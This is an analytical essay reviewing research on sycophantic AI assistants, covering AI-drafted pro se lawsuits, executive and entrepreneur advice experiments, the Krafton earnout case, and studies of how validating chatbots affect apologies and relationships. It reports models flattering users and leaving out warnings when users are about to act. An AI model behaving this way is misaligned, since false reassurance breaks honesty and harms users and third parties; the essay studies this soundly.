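The other explanation is that drafting a complaint used to be too hard or too expensive for many people with reasonable claims. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes Amr Abouelmagd, who fought a child-custody dispute as far as the US Supreme Court without a lawyer. He used ChatGPT to help write his motions, and won there in December 2025 when Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied an emergency motion in the case. Settlement figures also support this explanation. Shah and Levy count more than 900 settlements a quarter involving people without lawyers within 180 days of filing, up from about 390.

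Easier drafting seems the better explanation for most of the extra cases. The rise is steep in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and almost absent in areas such as patents, which depend less on that kind of writing. An assistant that flattered people about their claims would presumably flatter inventors too, so flattery doesn't explain this difference well. In Vermont, cases filed without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in 2024. Shah and Levy attribute the jump there to immigration applicants who chose that court strategically. These applicants already had a plan and needed help with the document more than encouragement. One Reddit guide told them how to draft the papers with Microsoft's Copilot.

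But the two explanations could both be true, and the court records can't show how much each contributes. Nobody has matched the cases to the conversations that preceded them. The records also leave out people whom an assistant talked out of suing, so they could show a rise in weak suits even if assistants discouraged more of them than they encouraged. The mix of outcomes could also stay stable if claims got weaker while complaints got better written. Extra dismissals don't necessarily mean weaker claims either, since a judge may dismiss a reasonable claim because the complaint is full of citations and short on facts.

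Before ChatGPT existed, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to research cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. So many people who sue alone would probably be better off with a frank warning, whether or not an assistant has encouraged them. Some may still want to be heard, and for them losing doesn't prove that suing was a bad decision.

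Courts do correct weak claims, which limits the claimant's losses to the $405 filing fee and some months of effort. But these claims also burden the defendant and the court. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, and each entry is a motion, order or hearing that someone must handle. A study that only measured whether users made good decisions for themselves would miss this burden on third parties.

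Most legal disputes never reach a federal court. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that American state courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and that around three-quarters involve at least one person without a lawyer. Many of these people are defendants, such as tenants facing eviction. False reassurance would more often lead them to turn down a reasonable settlement than to file a weak suit, and neither project could have detected that.

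### Yes-men before AI

Unlike a plaintiff, who eventually faces an opponent, a manager with a bad plan may never be challenged, because the people best placed to object often depend on the manager for their pay. Economists and psychologists studied this problem long before people could ask chatbots for advice.

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why subordinates conform even when their managers want the truth. In many jobs, nobody can directly measure whether an employee's report is accurate, so the manager compares it with what she already believes. The employee therefore does better by guessing her opinion and moving his report towards it. Stronger rewards make him work harder to find things out, but also make him more careful to agree.

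A simplified example shows how much information this can destroy. Suppose a manager and a subordinate each estimate next year's sales, and their errors are independent and of the same typical size. The subordinate has also picked up a hint of the manager's estimate, which is off by the same typical amount again. His own estimate differs from hers by two errors, his and hers, while the hint differs from hers by only one. If his pay depends on matching her, he should therefore give the hint twice as much weight:

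report = ⅓ × own estimate + ⅔ × hint

With an honest report, the manager could average two independent estimates and halve her expected squared error. The yes-man's report reduces it by at most a sixth, even if she knows exactly how he shades his reports, because she can't tell how far off his guess about her opinion was. He is still more useful than no adviser, much as the agreeable adviser B was in the earlier example.

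An AI assistant is in a similar position when users rate its replies, since they too compare advice with what they already think. Users usually say which way they are leaning, so the assistant doesn't have to guess. But a manager whose staff want promotion may hear more objections from an assistant that mildly favours her views than from any of them.

In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern used company records and surveys of American chief executives to study the effects of flattery. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues thought more highly of their own strategic judgement and were less likely to change strategy when their companies were doing badly.

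This is some of the best evidence that agreement can affect important decisions. The harm was a failure to change strategy, which is easy to miss because companies rarely record changes that nobody proposed. But the researchers could not assign flattery at random, and a chief executive who dislikes changing course may also attract or promote people who agree. The flattery also came from colleagues with something to gain, and may have been much stronger than an assistant's mild validation.

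### AI advice to entrepreneurs and executives

Two experiments on AI advice in business often come up in discussions of agreeable assistants. Both found that the advice made some people's results worse, but neither was designed to test whether the AI was too agreeable.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues report an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some owners could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for business advice over WhatsApp, and the others received a written guide. On average, the assistant made no clear difference to business performance. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with the assistant, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Shah and Levy mention the study as an exception to the more common finding that AI helps weaker workers most.

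Agreement could produce this pattern, because struggling owners may bring worse plans and so be hurt more by an assistant that approves whatever they propose. Ordinary bad advice would produce it just as well if successful owners know which suggestions to ignore. The study's exploratory analysis suggested a third possibility, that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. The experiment did not test a franker version of the assistant, so its result is evidence that AI advice can hurt some businesses but does little to explain why.

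The second experiment appeared in *Harvard Business Review* as *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025). Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Some then discussed the question with colleagues and others with ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the people who talked to colleagues.

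An assistant that agreed with everybody would have made optimists more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic. A general rise in optimism looks more like ChatGPT pushing everyone in the same direction, for example by predicting that a rising share price would keep rising. Agreement could still have contributed if most of the executives were already optimistic. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to report the change for optimists and pessimists separately, as Conlon and Schwardmann did for people leaning each way. Everyone also forecast the same company's share price, so the result depends heavily on how that price happened to move. The increase in confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend on the market.

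*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models fail to object when they should. Suppose a manager notices that teams using an AI tool get more done, and wants to buy it for everyone. The tool may help, or the best teams may have been the first to try it. Okumura wrote six scenarios like this, in which the evidence was too weak to show a cause, and gave them to four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

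The models could recognise that the evidence couldn't support a causal conclusion, but they usually left out that warning when someone was about to act on the evidence. The warning appeared in 92% to 100% of replies to requests for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% of replies to requests for practical business advice. It appeared in one of 200 replies to requests for a concrete recommendation or a supporting rationale.

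Okumura regards this as a subtle form of sycophancy, in which the model fits its caution to what the user expects. That may be right, but the experiment varied the purpose of the request, not which way the user leaned. A model asked for a plan may leave out doubts because nobody asked for them, whichever plan the user prefers. In a second test, Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the warning returned in 71% to 100% of cases. This is useful for managers to know, but the models could again have been complying with the user, since the request more or less named the missing objection.

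### Fortis Advisors v. Krafton

A recent lawsuit provides a rare record of what a chief executive asked a chatbot and what he then did. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio that makes the underwater game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million and promised up to $250 million more (an "earnout") if the studio earned enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its own chief executive in control of operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct.

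By May 2025 a sequel was nearly ready for its first release, and Krafton expected to owe about $192 million. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a Delaware court opinion, describes how Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, tried to avoid paying. Kim thought the contract was a bad deal and feared looking like a "pushover".

On June 2 Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the earnout and would expose the company to "lawsuit and reputation risk". He then consulted ChatGPT, which also replied that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park that under this contract "we can only be dragged around".

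ChatGPT then suggested a task force to negotiate a smaller payment or take over the studio, and he set one up. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT drafted a strategy that included locking down the studio's publishing rights and access to its code, telling fans that quality came first, preparing materials for a legal defence, and offering key staff money to stay. It also suggested taking outside advice. Over the next month Krafton followed most of these recommendations, and on July 1 it dismissed the three leaders.

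The plan failed in court in March 2026, when Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and gave the studio's chief executive his job back. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger explain in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the ruling also extended the earnout period by 258 days and left any damages for a later stage of the case.

So ChatGPT first told him something he didn't want to hear when it agreed with Park on the legal question that mattered most. It wrote the later strategy because he asked for one. If the founders had asked how to protect their earnout, it would probably have written them a plan too, and that plan wouldn't have shown whether it took their side either.

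The strategy may still count as false reassurance. A frank lawyer asked for the same document would surely have put the risk of breaking the contract at the top. The long extract in the judgment contains no such warning, though the full document may. The chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted some of his ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout, so nobody can check how he worded that question or what else the reply said.

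It is also unclear how much difference the chatbot made. The chief executive had already heard the main objection from a senior colleague and carried on, and others at Krafton were helping him. When talks with the studio stalled in late June, his head of strategy wrote that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover", and the chief executive replied, "Set a date."

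## What does it do to personal decisions and relationships?

Krafton's plan went before a judge, but nobody reviews most decisions about friends, partners and relatives. Suppose the nurse did send the letter demanding £1,500, and her colleague replied with his earlier message about the stiff gears. They no longer speak at work, and she asks an assistant whether she was wrong to send it. If the assistant says that anyone would have done the same, the quarrel may drag on, whereas asking how the letter must have looked to him may lead her to apologise.

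A question like hers has no established correct answer, so researchers have measured whether people feel they were in the right, whether they intend to make amends, and how satisfied they are with the people around them.

### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants read one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined being the poster. In each case, the top Reddit comment had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had excused them. Participants then saw either GPT-4o's original reply or a version rewritten to make the Reddit comment's arguments in the same style.

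In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers turned away about half of their recruits because those people couldn't recall a dispute very similar to one of four types, such as excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business. One version of the chatbot treated the user's conduct as justified and the other treated it as wrong.

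Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

| Endorsing reply compared with disapproving reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
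|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew far more about these than about conflicts described in a few paragraphs. Judging by the percentages, average willingness to repair after the live chats was about 4.4 with the endorsing chatbot and 4.9 with the disapproving one. Both are above the middle of the scale, so the typical person still leaned slightly towards making amends.

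All of these answers are about what participants intended to do. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person, which was the closest the research came to measuring behaviour. About 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the endorsing one. Nobody sent these messages, and the researchers didn't follow up the real conflicts to see who apologised.

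Neither a reply's tone nor its stated author made a significant difference to the effect. In the first experiment, some replies were warm and chatty and others machine-like, but both kinds shifted people's judgements about equally. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their view of the quarrel just as much. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective, so a reputation for neutrality could make an assistant's approval more persuasive.

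### What a neutral comparison changes

The figures in the table can't separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval, because there was no neutral group. In the live chats, people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 on average with the endorsing chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. If their average without any chat would have been 5.0, approval added 0.2 points and disapproval took away 0.8. If it would have been 4.4, approval added 0.8 points and disapproval took away 0.2.

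It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous and fairly minor disputes. The disapproving chatbot condemned the user whatever had happened, so some of the people it persuaded to apologise may have owed no apology. The imagined disputes at least had a crowd's verdict for comparison, and the endorsing reply moved people away from it.

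A later experiment partly provides the missing comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose team included Cheng and Lee, had 1,099 people consider conflict scenarios with either a sycophantic assistant or a neutral one. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other party more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective.

This null result suggests that much of the earlier effect came from the disapproval. But the outcomes were different, since a person can feel more justified, and less inclined to apologise, without thinking any worse of the other side. Users may also take neutral replies as quiet approval, and then a sycophantic assistant and a neutral one would have similar effects because both leave the user's account unchallenged. Either way, the 25% and 10% figures shouldn't be used to estimate how an ordinary assistant affects someone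 who would otherwise have had no advice.

The same result also casts doubt on one popular description of the research. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reported that users became "less empathetic". But the experiments mainly measured how much users felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, neither of which is empathy. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested perspective-taking, which is closer to empathy, they found no loss.

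### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

People usually confide in an assistant more than once, and they also have friends and relatives who may tell them they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues studied both facts in a series of experiments, which together are the best evidence so far on repeated use.

The researchers first asked 228 participants to describe a personal situation and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Participants wanted much more emotional support from people than from an AI (0.77 standard deviations), and more recognition of their strengths (0.64). They wanted practical information roughly equally from both.

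A sycophantic assistant provided what people said they wanted from friends. In a second experiment, 391 people discussed their situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognition of their strengths, but found it no more informative.

In the third experiment, 592 people each named a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice about a situation, then discussed that situation with one of the two assistants. Those who had talked to the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make the person they named understand them (0.18 standard deviations), and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26). The second finding matters more for decisions, because a friend can correct bad advice only if the person still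 brings them the problem, and an agreeable assistant seems to make that conversation feel a little less necessary.

The main experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people, chosen to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Most of them had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest used no assistant. The conversations covered topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The table compares people who had the sycophantic assistant with those who had the neutral one.

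| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real social contact | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong) | 0.01 higher | No |
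| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

Satisfaction with social contact averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic assistant and 5.70 with the neutral one, a small difference. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop in satisfaction to people comparing others with the AI. The neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than the AI on how well they felt understood, but the sycophantic group rated them only 0.13 points higher. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop. On this account, the assistant makes friends seem less understanding than before, although the friends have not changed. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not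 vary the gap separately, so something else could have caused both changes.

The rest of the table is more reassuring. The researchers found no significant effect on humility, feeling understood by other people, or self-flattery, which were three of the four outcomes they had named in advance as most important. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though they had preregistered it. People did not withdraw from their friends, and they were no more certain of their opinions than people with the neutral assistant.

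Participants expressed stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic assistant's advice, which was also more self-focused and less concerned with other people than the other assistants' advice. Together, these findings suggest worse treatment of other people, but the published results don't show how participants later treated their friends or relatives.

As with the experiments on conflict, the comparison limits what can be concluded. The neutral assistant was plainer than commercial products, so switching from a typical product to a slightly franker one would probably make less difference. The weekly surveys recorded social satisfaction, but the group without an assistant completed only the first and last surveys, so the difference could mean that the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it. The study could also have underestimated the effect, because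 each conversation started without memory of the previous ones and three weeks is short compared with how long many people have used these products.

### Do people act on the advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act on advice from AI. It followed 2,302 people, a representative sample of UK residents, for two to three weeks after one conversation. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

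At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The chatbot had also offered suggestions in the hobby conversations. People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice.

The 75.6% figure comes from people's own reports, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Agreement also inflates the figure. If a woman who is leaning towards leaving her job hears that leaving sounds right, and then leaves, she counts as having followed the advice even if it changed nothing. Luettgau and colleagues did not compare what people did with what they were already leaning towards, so the figure doesn't show how many decisions the chatbot changed.

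Participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the conversations did more than repeat people's own plans. The overall sycophancy of a conversation, as graded by another model, did not predict whether people followed the advice. Flattery, one part of sycophancy, did predict it, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and people who draw flattery out of a chatbot may differ in other ways from people who don't.

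The study also helps interpret the experiments on apologies. The intentions participants stated straight after the conversation strongly predicted what they later said they had done. This is some reason to think that a weaker intention to apologise leads to fewer apologies, though apologising to an estranged sister is probably harder than following most of GPT-4o's suggestions.

People don't follow everything an assistant tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This gives people some protection against crude errors, but less against mild validation, which normally comes with reasons that are sound but incomplete.

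Luettgau and colleagues found no measurable benefit from following the advice. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who had followed advice reported greater wellbeing than people who had not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people had become clearly more depressed or anxious by the follow-up, which could easily have been mistaken for harm caused by the chatbot if the study had had no control group.

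Wellbeing is an incomplete test of a decision. A person may feel fine three weeks after cutting off an old friend and then regret it for years. The study also had no group that discussed the same problems with a friend or a franker chatbot, so it provides little evidence about the effects of agreeableness itself. The researchers also added a filter to block harmful replies, though without it only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

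If people keep returning to whichever assistant agrees with them, it has more chances to affect their decisions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people talk to assistants with different personalities and opinions. Participants consistently preferred the assistants that shared their opinions, and trusted them more. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant from session to session. This feeling started higher and rose faster than with the neutral assistant. Most other reactions stayed flat or faded, including how good the conversations made people feel.

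### The person outside the conversation

The assistant's advice to the nurse also affects her colleague. If she doesn't apologise, he loses a friendship and works beside someone who thinks he cheated her. He never sees the conversation and can't give his side. Only she rates the reply, so a company could have a perfect record of user satisfaction without learning how the advice affected him.

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, significantly less often than disapproving replies did. This may be why sycophantic replies make people less willing to apologise, since earlier research found that people who focus on themselves are less inclined to make amends. An assistant could have this effect without praising the nurse if it discussed her feelings and legal position at length but never asked about his.

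The harm is greater when both people in a dispute consult an assistant. Suppose two sisters have each said something unkind, and each apologises independently with the same probability as the people who wrote messages about the imagined disputes. If both get disapproving replies, the chance that neither apologises is 25% × 25%, or about 6%. If both get endorsing replies, it is 50% × 50%, or 25%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real sisters respond to each other and one apology often brings another. But a moderate effect on each person can have a larger effect on the relationship when only one of them needs to give way.

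Other people can also correct someone's judgment. The colleague can tell the nurse how the letter felt, and her husband can tell her she was unfair. In *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments about AI companions, one commenter valued having a husband who disagreed with her because it kept her out of an "echo chamber". The finding that people spent no less time with others suggests that this correction mostly still happens, though it may be weaker for a problem someone has just talked through with an assistant.

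A third party's interests shouldn't always prevail. A brother who keeps borrowing money and never repays it wants his sister to feel guilty about refusing, but an assistant that supports her refusal harms only his chance of another loan. Making people less likely to apologize does harm when they owe an apology. None of these experiments included reports from the other person in a real quarrel on whether an apology was due or was ever made.

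### When validation helps

Some people need to hear that they are not to blame. A woman whose partner tells her that every argument is her fault may ask an assistant whether she is overreacting. The disapproving chatbot in the live chats would have told her, politely, that her behaviour was unjustified. Cheng and colleagues studied only minor disputes, partly to avoid distressing anyone, so their results do not cover cases like hers. A rule that assistants should challenge users more could do her real harm.

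Supporting her would not be sycophancy if the facts justify it, but the assistant has only her account. If her partner described the same arguments and asked whether he was right to be angry, an assistant that sides with whoever is writing would reassure him too.

Simple agreement may not even help her. If she writes that she is probably being too sensitive, an assistant that defers to her opinion will agree, while one that flatters her will say she has done nothing wrong. Both are sycophantic, but they push her in opposite directions. An agreeable assistant therefore doesn't reliably protect people who doubt themselves too much, and it may harm them if it takes their self-criticism at face value.

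Better evidence supports the value of a sympathetic manner. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* compared a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change, with one that confronted them about smoking. Almost everyone enjoyed the conversations, and many valued being able to talk without judgment. A few users of the confrontational version said they had felt coerced. Someone who feels judged may leave before hearing the assistant's objection.

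*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of delusions associated with AI, reports that people in mental health settings also describe kind and validating conversations with AI as a good experience. But it warns that feeling understood can make a person hold a false belief more firmly, whatever the belief is. So the comfort is real, but it isn't evidence that the advice was sound.

An assistant can show that it has understood someone without agreeing with them. In two experiments, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults talk about politics with a chatbot. When the chatbot listened actively, people became less hostile towards political opponents, showed more intellectual humility, and were more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, three weeks of agreement about personal problems had no such effect on humility. The topics and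 the length of use differed, so the comparison is not a direct test, but it suggests that the benefits of being heard don't depend on being told one is right.

The advice people would get without an assistant may also be worse. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI replies to requests for advice about wellbeing with the most popular replies on Reddit, and ranked the AI's higher overall, for effectiveness and for warmth. A person with a patient and honest friend may lose something by asking an assistant first, but people who could otherwise ask only a forum of strangers, or nobody, probably gain from it, even if the reply is a little too kind.

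## When do small effects add up to a large harm?

A reply that is a little too kind usually does no damage. A very large number of them are more likely to do serious harm if their effects point in the same direction, because the effects then add up instead of cancelling out as random errors tend to.

### Bias and noise

Suppose that talking to an assistant makes decisions worse by an average of b, and that individual results vary around this average with a standard deviation of s. If the results are independent of one another, the total harm over N decisions is:

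total harm = Nb, give or take about s√N

The random part grows only with the square root of N, because some people's good luck offsets other people's bad luck. In the table, b is 0.001 and s is 1, so the average harm is a thousandth of the ordinary variation between decisions.

| Number of decisions | Harm from the bias (Nb) | Typical random variation (s√N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
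| 100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Over 10,000 decisions, the random variation is much larger than the bias, so the total could easily be a benefit. Over 100 million, the bias is ten times the random variation, so the total is almost certainly a harm. The bias and the random variation are equal when N is (s/b)², which here is a million decisions. If one ChatGPT account in a hundred is used for a consequential decision each week, users reach a million such decisions in less than a day.

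A harm can be almost certain and still be small. If one standard deviation were worth £100, the bias would cost 10p per decision, or £10 million over 100 million decisions. Benefits add up in the same way. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on average than no chat did.

The total also has to measure the quality of decisions, not the choices themselves. If one saver puts £5,000 too much into shares and another puts in £5,000 too little, the average investment is right but both are worse off. An adviser that erred at random would therefore also do harm on average. An agreeable assistant, which encourages people on both sides, may leave the average choice unchanged while lowering the average quality. It lowers the average quality only if people lean the wrong way often enough, or badly enough, to outweigh the cases in which encouragement helps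 someone who is right.

### Many people at small risk

Doctors and public health officials have long had to decide whether to concentrate on a few people in great danger or many in slight danger. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that the larger group can produce more cases of a disease. In one of his examples, the risk of Down's syndrome was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But because mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, they had 51% of the babies with the condition, compared with 13% for mothers aged 40 and over. *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, an analysis of worldwide data, found that risk is similarly spread along a continuum for heart disease, stroke and several other major illnesses.

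The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. If about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users show signs of a mental health crisis, that is 840,000 people, and other users outnumber them by about 1,400 to one. Those other users would therefore account for most cases of harm from over-agreement unless people in crisis were more than 1,400 times as likely to be harmed. But the group with more cases may not suffer more harm in total, because a worsening psychosis is far more serious than overpaying for a car.

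Rose's argument fails for some diseases. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of ways to reduce smoking, notes that targeting high-risk people can be more efficient when many of the cases arise among them. *From general to specific* criticises HIV programmes in sub-Saharan Africa on these grounds. For two decades the programmes largely targeted the general population, although a small group at extremely high risk may account for the most cases. Nobody has measured how harm from agreeable assistants is distributed, but it could also be concentrated, perhaps among people who talk to one for hours a day and have nobody else to ask.

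Rose also explained why a cause that affects everyone is hard to detect. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. If all popular assistants were equally biased towards agreeing with their users, researchers comparing good and bad decision-makers would likewise find differences in experience or temperament and miss the assistants' contribution.

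### A small shift in the average, a larger one at the extremes

When average decision quality drops slightly, serious mistakes can increase by a large percentage. The table assumes that decision quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that every decision gets worse by 0.1 standard deviations.

| How far below the original average | Share of decisions before | Share after | Relative increase |
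|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 SD | 15.9% | 18.4% | 16% |
| More than 2 SD | 2.3% | 2.9% | 26% |
| More than 3 SD | 0.13% | 0.19% | 38% |

If a serious mistake is any decision more than 2 standard deviations below average, the shift adds about 6,000 serious mistakes per million decisions. Rose made a similar calculation with data from the Framingham heart study. He estimated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to about a 30% reduction in the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

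A shift of 0.1 is close to the size of some effects in the experiments on AI advice, but it is a hundred times the bias in the earlier example. A shift of 0.001, equal to that bias, would raise the share of serious mistakes from 2.275% to 2.280%, or 54 more per million.

The table's figures also depend on all decisions shifting equally. If the average stayed the same but the spread widened by 5%, serious mistakes would rise to 2.8%, nearly as much as with the 0.1 shift. An assistant could also make serious mistakes rarer while making the average decision a little worse, if it caught the worst blunders but encouraged ordinary plans slightly too much. An average effect from an experiment can't show which of these is happening.

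### A worked example

A rough estimate of the population burden, meaning the total harm compared with a stated alternative, needs only a few quantities. Here the alternative is a franker assistant with the same information:

extra bad decisions = N × u × m × h

N is the number of decisions, u is the share in which the user's plan is unsound, and m is the share of those unsound plans for which the agreeable assistant leaves out a warning that the franker one would have given. The last factor, h, is the share of those missing warnings that the user would have heeded. All the values below are hypothetical.

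| Input | Hypothetical value | Decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (N) | 100 million | 100 million |
| Plan is unsound (u) | 20% | 20 million |
| Assistant leaves out the warning (m) | 10% | 2 million |
| User would have heeded it (h) | 10% | 200,000 |

On these figures, agreeableness causes 200,000 worse decisions, or one in every 500. Most might cost the user only a few pounds, but some might cost far more, so a full estimate would also multiply this number by the average loss.

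Now suppose that the assistant's information also prevents 500,000 errors that people would have made on their own. The franker assistant has the same information and prevents them too, so users of the agreeable one still make 200,000 more bad decisions. But the agreeable assistant is clearly better than none. The net gain is 300,000 decisions if all 200,000 people would otherwise have thought of the warning themselves or heard it from a friend, and the full 500,000 if none of them would have.

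A franker assistant would also object to some sound plans. The example includes 80 million of them. If the franker assistant wrongly warned against an extra 1% and users heeded a tenth of those warnings, 80,000 people would give up a sound plan. If giving up a sound plan does as much harm as going ahead with a bad one, the franker assistant's advantage shrinks from 200,000 decisions to 120,000. The advantage disappears if the extra false warnings reach 2.5% of sound plans.

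Researchers have no good estimates of these inputs for everyday decisions. If each of the three percentages could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about 7,400 to 5.4 million.

### Do effects this small matter?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to take very small effects seriously. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variation in a single turn at bat in major-league baseball comes from differences in the players' skill. A typical regular player gets a hit about 27% of the time, with a standard deviation between players of about 2.5 percentage points. Skill therefore explains this share of the variation:

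0.025² ÷ (0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.003

A baseball player's batting skill explains about a third of 1% of the variance in whether he gets a hit in a single at-bat. When Abelson asked psychologists and graduate students at Yale to estimate that figure, their median guess was 25%. Yet skill clearly matters over a season, because each player's hits accumulate and a team usually needs several close together to score. Abelson concluded that researchers shouldn't dismiss a tiny effect if it is reliably different from zero and has substantial potential to accumulate.

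Funder and Ozer developed this argument in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019). The baseball figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05, and a typical player bats about 550 times in a season. They imagined an agreeable new college student who has 20 conversations a day. She reaches 550 conversations in under a month, and if her agreeableness improves each one by an equally small amount, her popularity should be noticeable by then. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, the same as the shift in the table of serious mistakes.

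Consequential decisions are much rarer than conversations. Someone who takes one to an assistant every week would need more than ten years to reach 550 decisions. If one ChatGPT account in a hundred brought such a decision each week, all users together would reach that number in about half a minute, but they don't share the results as a baseball team does. The total may therefore matter a great deal to a regulator even if it hardly matters to any one user. Rose found the same problem in medicine, where a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer each person very little.

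Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow went further in *Small Effects* (2022), arguing that complex psychological phenomena probably have many causes, each with a small effect, and that demanding large effects rewards exaggerated results. They added that small effects can matter when they build up over time or reach many people. Maier and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, suggesting that even small systematic differences in its advice could change behaviour across a population. But they found no significant difference in what people gave to charity, so their experiment doesn't meet Abelson's first condition.

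In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues argue against assuming that small effects matter. They found that 31 of the 48 papers citing Götz and colleagues did so to argue that an effect was important, and that none of the 48 considered any argument against its importance. Anvari and colleagues accept that repetition, scale and chains of consequences can amplify an effect. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, for example, messages about voting also influenced recipients' friends. But other mechanisms weaken effects, and researchers who claim that an effect matters should explain why these won't cancel it out.

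A set of American programmes meant to improve marriages drew on research with middle-class couples but served poorer ones. They helped at one site, had no effect at six and did harm at another. Multiplying the average effect from the original research by the number of couples served would have given a badly misleading total. The results of short experiments on AI advice may apply just as poorly to decisions about illness or divorce.

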